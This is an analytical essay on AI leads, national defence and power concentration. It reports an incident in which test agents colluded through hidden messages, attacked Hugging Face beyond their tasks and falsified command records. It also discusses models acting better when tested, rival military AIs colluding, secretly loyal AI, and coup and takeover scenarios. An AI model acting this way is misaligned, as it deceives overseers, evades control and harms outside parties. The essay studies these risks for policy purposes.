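Comparing an American lead in AI with a Chinese one assumes that each side's AI works for that side. That is safe to assume of missiles, which have no aims of their own, but a frontier model works out its own steps towards a goal, and its developers can't write that goal into it directly. They train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, then have to infer from its behaviour which goal it has learned. It may have learned to do what its owners want or whatever earns a high score, and the difference may not show until the two conflict. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

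A misaligned AI defender can do more harm than an outsider with the same abilities because its owners have already given it access. A foreign hacker has to break into a hospital's network, while an AI that repairs the hospital's software has permission to change it. The AI could also do harm without being hostile. If its developers reward it for a low number of reported break-ins, it could earn the reward by altering the reports instead of stopping intruders.

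### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

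METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The trouble began with tasks that ExploitGym's developers had accidentally made impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

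The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group learn something. They also studied how to falsify the records of their work. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run, although all the examples METR saw were small. METR's report describes one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

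METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR thinks the report discloses every important removal. The investigation stopped at 13 July and did not cover a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company described at the Black Hat security conference.

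None of this shows that the agents wanted power or wished OpenAI harm. They may have been trying too hard to pass a test, as a commenter suggested on Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). That would still be a serious fault in a defender, because wars and emergencies produce many tasks that can't be done, and a government needs its AI to report when it has failed.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes a darker view in a personal essay, writing that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then corrupt the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while governments and armed forces came to depend on the same systems. The later steps are speculative,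 but people will soon be able to check the first.

### How much good behaviour in tests proves

There is some reason to think such behaviour is unusual. In June 2026, a month before the attack, Anthropic described misalignment in current models as rare, although *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the company's warning that cases could become more frequent as models build their successors. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic, accepted in December that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

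Neither statement gives a failure rate. Tests may not settle the matter, because a model could behave better when it suspects it is being tested. The ExploitGym agents had already looked for ways to make their cheating seem legitimate to a scorer they believed would read their records.

Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If it behaves the same way in real use, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. But if it suspects a test in 960 of those cases and behaves better when it does, only the other 40 show how it normally behaves. Testers can then be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 7 per cent of the time. Even 0.3 per cent could be too high for a country that runs a million copies, since 3,000 of them might fail in the same situation.

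This is a worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were in a test and misbehaved anyway. Still, good results from a model that recognises most of its tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

### When both sides depend on AI

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If every country's armed forces use AI, each country will eventually depend on its own AI for protection from other countries' AI. A government that came to distrust its AI could then not switch it off without leaving the country open to attack.

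Cotra expects developers to train these systems in broadly similar ways, which could easily give the systems incentives to undermine human control. If the American and Chinese military systems were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments from power, even if they had different goals. Each might prefer a share of control to taking orders from people or risking destruction in a war with the other.

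Two countries' AI systems are much more likely to both be severely misaligned if their developers train them in similar ways. Suppose each system has a one in five chance of being severely misaligned. If the two chances are independent, both systems are misaligned in 4 per cent of cases. If the developers use the same methods, and so always succeed or fail together, both are misaligned in 20 per cent of cases.

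To collude, the two systems would both have to be misaligned, and they would also need a way to negotiate without either government noticing and some reason to trust each other's promises. If one were loyal, it could report the other's offer. The Hugging Face attack makes secret contact more plausible, because agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another and divided up the work. But those agents all belonged to one company and had similar goals, so they are poor evidence of how rival systems with different goals would behave.

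Cotra's argument also depends on how completely armed forces come to rely on AI. Many defences that work now, such as offline backups, respirators and decoy missile trucks, don't need a frontier model. A country that keeps them can switch off an AI it no longer trusts and still have some protection. But if Amodei is right that only comparable AI can counter an enemy's AI, the country can't switch off its own without losing its defence against the enemy's. So the stronger the case for the Need premise, the more the protective claim depends on Obedience.

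### Amodei's case for slowing down

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI development and that their main task was not to waste their advantage. By June it was also saying that a slowdown would probably be good if it were possible. Under the company's conditions, which Goldstein quotes, several leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same rules and check that the others had stopped, although training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Goldstein noticed that this part of Anthropic's argument never mentioned China.

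In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He had also seen from the Hugging Face attack what a large group of misaligned agents could do, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, because less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

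Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act on their own for long. Studying them would have taught researchers little about how to prevent those dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, if they have the time.

Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead of China. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and would be a military threat even if they avoided those risks. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet treats it as an obedient tool of the state when he writes about China. That is a little unfair, because the passage considers both possibilities. Amodei's confidence in American companies is odder, since he wrote the essay partly because one of them had lost control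 of its agents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls for a law that would make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. This would give testers time to find faults before the model could pass them on. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How much lead a slowdown would cost

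Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it continued throughout.

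Recent estimates put Chinese models at most nine months behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories carried on at full speed, American companies could lose 40 to 55 per cent of that lead by the time AI could do most office work. They would lose less if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models. *America First* describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model, and so raises the question of whether it could slow down alone.

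The benefit to a country is harder to estimate. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A somewhat longer lead might give democracies much of the time they need if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, no plausible lead is long enough and they need an agreement with China.

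### Critics who want more speed and critics who want a halt

Leavy, who called Amodei's plan a gift to China, thinks the United States can win either by building the open-weight models that everyone else uses or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both. China is already ahead in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen model in six months. Leavy agrees with Donald Trump that whoever wins AI wins, but that is true only if the winner's AI does what the winner wants. Open-weight models make that harder to ensure, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can't recall the copies.

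Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic can still be right about the danger, but its commercial interest in a slowdown is a good reason for somebody else to set the pace.

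Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under this plan, American companies would resume only if negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's highest safety standards are "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to set an example the company pushes others to race too.

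Beijing has so far rejected a slowdown and called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think this may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. They also warn that methods for checking whether a laboratory has slowed down are at an early stage. The think tank IFP recommends using US talks with China to prepare such checks. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful even if neither side slowed down.

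### Models that their own makers distrust

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control even in internal tests. Employees were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies, offer narrower products to a few customers, or stop training stronger models.

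The sources were anonymous, and some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

If these employees are right, the national lead is a misleading measure of protection. A hospital's protection depends on how far the best model its defenders can safely use is ahead of the best model an attacker can use. Suppose a company's internal model is a year ahead of the attackers' model but nobody dares connect it to a hospital network, and the company's released model is three months ahead. The hospital's lead is then three months, not a year. Attackers mind unreliability less, so they may also use a model that defenders would reject.

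### What to check before relying on it

A government that wants to use powerful AI for defence should first give the AI tasks it can't complete, to see whether it reports the failure, looks for a way to cheat or tries to hide what it did. Testers should then compare these results with its behaviour over months of ordinary, low-risk work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They should also run many copies together, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently when it can contact hundreds of others.

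The AI's actions need to be recorded by equipment it can't alter, or investigators may be reading an account that it has changed. After an incident, outside investigators need to be able to run the same models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. METR has urged this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Evaluators who work inside the companies could help, but Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) warns that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

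Armed forces and hospitals should also practise working without the AI. If an air-defence unit can't cope during a week-long exercise with its AI switched off, its commanders won't be able to switch it off in a war, whatever they learn about it. Both should keep enough trained people and older equipment to operate without it.

It makes sense to start by using AI for work that people can check before they rely on it. For example, programmers can test a patch, and a computer can check a proof about software. A commander can't similarly check what a drone swarm will do once the enemy has jammed its radio links, so an AI should have to meet a much higher standard before it controls one.

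## The danger from those who control the protecting AI

If the Obedience premise holds, and the AI reliably does what its owners want, it will also obey an owner who wants to cancel an election. The Trust premise, that the owners will use the AI to benefit the population, therefore matters most in that case.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the television editor Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are not real people and that AI generates their faces and voices. Such presenters won't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did, and Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, quotes Simonyan as pleased that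 they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes.

Rulers have always depended on people to guard the palace, draw up lists of suspects and fire on crowds, and any of these people might do what Ovsyannikova did. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in detail what could happen when AI does these jobs. They point out that needing so many people spreads power through a society, even under a dictator. In mature democracies soldiers hardly ever attempt a coup, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

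Civil servants can also resist by working slowly, leaking information or refusing to cooperate. Maria Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that they can do this because politicians don't know exactly what their officials think or do. AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, so a leader can find and punish disloyal officials without replacing everyone.

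Governments are also handing decisions to AI. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier report in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) that in April the US government disclosed 3,611 current or planned uses of AI, 70 per cent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. Many of these uses may be harmless, but when AI takes over a decision from an official, the official can no longer refuse to make it.

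People's refusal to carry out violent orders has never been a dependable check on rulers. In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined the largest protests since 1979, and the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Iran's rulers had to find enough people willing to shoot, and they did, but a ruler with an army of obedient drones would not have to find any.

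A lead in AI makes this danger greater. A government needs drones, cyberweapons and intelligence analysis at least as good as a great power's to hold that power off, and no domestic opposition has anything comparable. Some defences, such as software patches, air filters and anti-ship missiles, are much harder to turn against the population. The danger comes mainly from AI that watches people, chooses whom to arrest or controls weapons that work on a city street.

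### How an AI-enabled coup could happen

Forethought's report considers AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Forethought identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

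Open loyalty could come about without anyone plotting a coup. Suppose an army buys combat robots in a hurry because a rival is threatening war. The head of state is the army's lawful commander, so the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state's orders, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Human soldiers can face the same uncertainty, but each makes up their own mind, while thousands of copies of one model will probably all reach the same conclusion.

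A secretly loyal AI would do its job and pass its tests while waiting for instructions from someone else. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. It may become harder to find as AI improves, especially if the company that built the AI has much better tools than its inspectors.

Exclusive access could grow out of sensible precautions. Restricting access to an AI model gave Firefox's developers time to fix their browser before attackers had a similar model. For the same reason, a company might keep an AI that designs weapons away from the public and from most of its own staff. But the company's chief executive, or a president citing national security, might insist on using it without monitoring.

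One of Forethought's fictional scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges the country's leading AI work into a single project to build superintelligence for national security, and puts a scientist called Nathan Reeves in charge. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI that obeys only him, so no colleague is left who might report him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. Outside testers, who have weaker AI, don't detect it. The armed forces then start using drones, tanks and communication networks that depend on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself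 head of state.

Reeves doesn't start out as a would-be dictator, and after he has replaced the researchers, he needs nobody's help. But he can succeed only if the government puts all its best AI in one project, AI takes over the research completely, every inspection fails, and the armed forces let one supplier's AI control their weapons. If each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent.

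Other routes to a coup need fewer steps. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough because they could stop other forces from intervening. Plotters often succeed by convincing everyone else that they have already won. If most officers relied on the same AI for advice, someone who hacked it could use it to tell them all at once that the army supported the coup. This could work even if human soldiers still held all the weapons.

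A coup could also start with AI that only seems loyal, which might put the plotters in power and later take power for itself. The post *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which introduces their report, describes AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups as very similar processes in which a superhuman AI seizes power, for itself in a takeover and for a small group in a coup. The post rates coups as comparable in importance to takeovers but much more neglected.

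### Could a company overpower a state?

When Cotra wrote in June 2026, the leading AI companies had been within a few months of one another for about two years. Cotra thinks a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI does most AI research, because the same few months would then produce a much larger gap in capability. If AI's capability, on some useful measure, doubles every year, a company three months ahead has AI about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as capable.

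Cotra suggests that at some point neither the police nor any other company's AI might be able to defend against the leading company's AI. The government would then have to buy protection against that AI from the company itself. If the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the AI systems working for the government would in effect be foreign agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI to anyone and use it to develop weapons in private.

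So far, the US government has had more power than AI companies. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable model, and three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from it. Schneier writes that the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. Gunitsky writes that the order covered Anthropic's two most advanced models and that the shutdown lasted until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. But Anthropic obeyed the law, and Cotra is worried about a company that no longer has to obey it.

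In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, doubts that anyone could take over the armed forces through software. The paper is about takeover by a rogue AI, but much of its argument also applies to a chief executive with a loyal one. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of the military's equipment, which generally isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and thinks that hostile AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. The armed forces also change slowly, and used 8-inch floppy disks in their nuclear command systems until 2019.

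This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by hackers in the next few years. It is a weaker argument against a takeover by a president, who can already give lawful orders to people. It also complicates the claim that AI can protect a population, because if the armed forces adopt AI too slowly for anyone to seize them through it, they may also adopt it too slowly to gain much protection from a lead of a few months.

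A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. Nationalisation would reduce the danger of a private army, but it would give the executive branch a lot of control over whom the AI obeys.

### Losing power without a coup

People can also lose control of their government while elections continue. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI that automates AI research in 2029. The US government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

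By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another AI company, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China win, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI assistants about the merger get persuasive arguments in its favour, usually from a model made by one of the two companies. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly, but they don't need to, because their AI already drafts most of the proposals, assesses them and controls what the other council members read.

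A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and employed. If most of its money came from a few AI companies, it would have less reason to do so. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by natural resources tend to become less accountable to their people. Workers would also lose the power that striking gives them if AI could do their jobs.

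Hadshar also considers a company or country that becomes richer than the rest of the world combined. No company now earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. Suppose one reached 1 per cent, then doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent. It would have half the world's income after about seven years and 99 per cent after about 14. Dominance on that scale would therefore require extraordinary growth for more than a decade, with no successful competitor and no government intervention, whereas capturing one government would take much less money.

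Several things could prevent such an outcome. Competition might keep good AI cheap and widely available, or rapid self-improvement might stall before one company got far ahead. AI could also help citizens monitor their governments. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also gives activists new ways to organise and hold governments to account.

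It is hard to say how likely any of this is. Hadshar judges some of the mechanisms behind extreme concentration "decently likely" but doesn't calculate a probability. The essay also reports that leading AI researchers see a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but that is a forecast of when the technology might exist, not of how likely anyone is to seize power with it. Past coups are a weak guide too. More than 200 succeeded in about 60 years, or three or four a year, but hardly any of them were in mature democracies, and none of the plotters had AI that could replace soldiers.

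### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The conflict between protection and freedom is older than today's AI models. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

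To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet only by explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret further. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal. Even in the more hopeful version, attackers destroy many cities, and the authorities resort to using informants and constant monitoring, and to executing on the spot people who keep forbidden materials.

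Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that involve vital national interests. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

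Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. If it is true, police can't wait until after a crime to act, because even one successful attack could be too many. Being able to survive any invention that lets individuals kill millions would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. In some cases the system would have to be running before anyone made the invention. Bostrom sees this as a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, but one that other considerations may outweigh. Narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, would give partial protection.

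AI could make such surveillance affordable, because a state would no longer need a huge staff to watch every camera and read every message. But a government that can stop any small group from secretly making a weapon can also stop one from secretly organising an opposition. Even if the government that built the system used it only against terrorists, a later tyrant would inherit it.

China has already seen a small example of such misuse. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its health code system gave people a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, depositors in Henan province who feared for their savings tried to travel to protest against several rural banks. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to keep them away.

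### What surveillance does well and badly

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI surveillance is less powerful than people claim, because dangerous people are so rare. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will probably catch nearly all of the ten but wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Officials can reduce the false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but then it misses more real threats.

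False alarms are a bigger problem when a system is looking for the rare attackers Bostrom has in mind. Suppose 1 person in 10 million wants to release a plague. A country of 300 million would have 30 such people, and a system with the same accuracy would wrongly flag 3 million others.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true of a single test, but powerful AI could easily investigate each flagged person again. If three checks were each 99 per cent accurate and made unrelated mistakes, false alarms would fall from 3 million to 300, and the system would still catch about 29 of the 30 attackers. But the mistakes would often be related. A virologist who buys laboratory equipment and reads about epidemics might look suspicious in every check. A nearly perfect system would therefore be very hard to build, but the arithmetic does not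 rule it out.

A surveillance system could be poor at protecting people and still be good at repressing them, which matters for the Trust premise. AI is much better at finding someone the authorities already know about than someone they don't. A protective government has to find unknown attackers, while a tyrant mostly wants to find known journalists and opposition leaders. A tyrant can also tolerate far more false alarms, since innocent people who fear arrest may keep quiet too.

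Even then, surveillance doesn't stop all resistance. In November 2022 protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. Beijing eased its Covid rules within weeks, though it detained some of the protesters. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests, although surveillance may well have prevented some other protests.

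### Can a ruler trust the machines?

A would-be tyrant also has to keep control of the AI. In an October 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, which Gunitsky summarises in his essay, he and Schneier start from the old problem that a general able to win wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Dictators therefore often prefer loyal fools to capable helpers, and govern badly as a result. AI seems to give them capable help without the risk of disloyalty, because they can use it to watch their helpers or replace them.

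Using AI to monitor the officials a government relies on can provoke their resistance. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

A ruler who replaces human helpers with AI depends on the engineers who maintain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose new ones. The ruler can't judge their work, and they could delay a warning by a few hours or make a camera network fail while a rival marched on the capital. Russia already treats such people carefully. When IT specialists began to leave the country in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferred their military service.

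Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its giant new data centre. The US government could cut off access, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. This check doesn't apply to the United States, which has its own frontier companies and, according to most versions of the protective claim, should be in the lead.

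The argument from engineers may also stop holding as AI improves. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation by itself. If AI could also maintain and inspect itself, a ruler might need no engineers. Until then, engineers limit what a ruler can safely order, but they don't necessarily protect anyone else. The Praetorian Guard, for example, replaced emperors without giving other Romans a say in who ruled them.

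For now, rulers also need people to act on what the AI finds. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that a regime's enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey. Police robots would largely remove that obstacle, so the number of a government's armed machines is a better warning sign than the number of its cameras.

### Would a foreign autocracy be worse?

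People who want democracies to lead can reply that somebody will probably have the most powerful AI, and that it is better for a government with courts, elections and a free press to have it than one that already imprisons its critics. Amodei accepts that a democracy could turn its AI on its own people, but still thinks democracies need AI to resist autocracies.

A large lead in AI could reduce the danger from foreign states while raising the danger at home, so the two need to be compared. Suppose a country without a lead has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a foreign autocracy's control and a 2 per cent chance of a seizure of power at home, and that both outcomes would be equally bad. If a large lead cuts the foreign danger to 3 per cent and raises the domestic danger to 6 per cent, the total falls from 12 to 9 per cent and the lead is worth having. If it instead raises the domestic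 danger to 12 per cent, the total rises to 15 per cent and the country is worse off. Nobody knows the real figures, but any argument for seeking a lead should account for both dangers.

A nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI can probably still deter an invasion, so its people have some protection from a foreign autocracy. Nuclear weapons don't protect them from their own government, because nobody can deter a coup by threatening to bomb their own capital. The case for accepting some domestic danger is stronger in a country like Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that claims its territory.

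People also have to trust leaders they haven't chosen yet. If each new leader has a 1 in 20 chance of trying to use AI to keep power, and any attempt would succeed, the chance that at least one of the next ten does so is about 40 per cent. A democracy's courts and elections lower that chance only if they still work when the government no longer needs many people to carry out its orders.

Amodei recognises that several countries could each have AI strong enough to deter the others and still use it to repress their own people. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades, but this did not protect Soviet dissidents from their own government. Rivalry can also increase the domestic danger, because a government that fears attack has a reason to deploy armed AI quickly and to dismiss worries about coups as speculative.

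A country's lead in AI could also make a coup there more damaging for the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best way for someone to take over the world might be to first seize the country with the most advanced AI. That country's lead, which was meant to stop a foreign dictator from dominating the world, would then help the coup's leader do so.

### Sharing control without arming attackers

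Sharing the AI more widely could reduce the danger of concentrated control, but it can also arm attackers. In the earlier example, giving a dangerous skill to 100 million people instead of 1 million raised the expected number of attacks from one a decade to 10 a year.

| Who holds the most capable AI | Protection from hostile states | Protection from misuse | Danger of a seizure of power at home |
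|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Potentially strong, but may provoke rivals | Strong while nobody else has the capability | High, because one leader may control both the AI and the army |
| One company | Depends on its cooperation with the government | Depends on its own rules and security | Low while the state can shut it down, high if it can't |
| Several independent bodies | Good if they cooperate, though slower decisions may cost time | Good if all of them keep the AI secure | Lower, provided none of them can win alone |
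| Everyone | Weak against states that can run many more copies | Poor against pathogens, better against flaws that users can fix | Lower, but owners of the most computing power keep an advantage |

"Several independent bodies" could mean competing companies, a legislature, courts or allied governments. A few holders may be better than one or a great many. Suppose a seizure of power needs every holder to cooperate, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing. The chance that all are willing is 10 per cent with one holder and 0.1 per cent with three. Suppose each holder also has a 1 per cent chance a year of having a copy stolen. The yearly chance of a theft is then 1 per cent with one holder, about 3 per cent with three and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. The second and third holders provide most of the protection from a coup, while every holder after that adds to the danger of theft.

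Sharing control only works if the holders are independent. Three agencies under the same president may all give in to the same pressure, and three companies that use the same supplier may all have the same hidden fault. Sharing also assumes that no holder can seize power alone. If any one of them could do so by striking first, having three would raise the danger from 10 to 27 per cent. So whether sharing makes people safer depends partly on whether the AI favours attack or defence.

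Sharing can conflict with safety in another way. Cotra notes that keeping several companies at the same level would prevent any of them from dominating, but that a closer race would leave them less time to make sure their AI is under control. Keeping them level would also be difficult.

The conflict is less severe if governments treat different AI abilities differently. Forethought proposes sharing general intellectual and strategic abilities widely, if possible with the public, but putting weapons development under close government oversight. The AI a legislature needs to read the president's contracts and spot an illegal order doesn't have to be able to design viruses. Hacking is harder to deal with, because inspecting a military system for weaknesses takes the same skills as taking it over.

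## Choosing safeguards on those who control the AI

A country that builds AI for its defence also has to decide what its own leaders, officials and companies may do with it. Nearly every safeguard on them weakens the country's protection somewhat. A rule that stops a president from turning drones on a crowd may also slow the drones down in a war, and letting companies refuse to help a tyrant also lets them refuse an elected government.

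### Limits on what the government may do

Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He regards mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He finds it harder to draw the line on autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, because democracies have good reasons to use both. He wants close scrutiny of these uses, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

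Existing law already forbids some of this, but legislators and judges developed it when officials could read and listen to far less. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects Americans from unreasonable searches, yet Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating it. AI could then transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. American agencies can also buy data that people have shared with companies such as internet providers, then analyse it in bulk.

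In June 2026, Amodei called for a law to close this data loophole. He would also ban the army, and ideally the police, from using fully autonomous weapons against Americans at home. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case, so that officials couldn't win just by having the better model. For autonomous weapons used abroad, he wants to give a legal panel or the courts an off switch, have developers train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both.

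The domestic bans do little to weaken defense against a foreign army, since shooting down a missile doesn't require monitoring citizens' conversations. They weaken protection against misuse more, because a terrorist may live in the country. Police who need a named suspect before they can search people's data will miss some attackers whom nobody suspected. The loss may be modest, though, because searches without a named suspect produce so many false alarms.

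An off switch is riskier because no judge can review a decision to fire at a missile that will land in two minutes, and an enemy who forged a court order could turn off the air defences. A government could reduce this risk by letting air defences fire on their own and keeping the switch for slower decisions, such as whether to send armed drones into a city.

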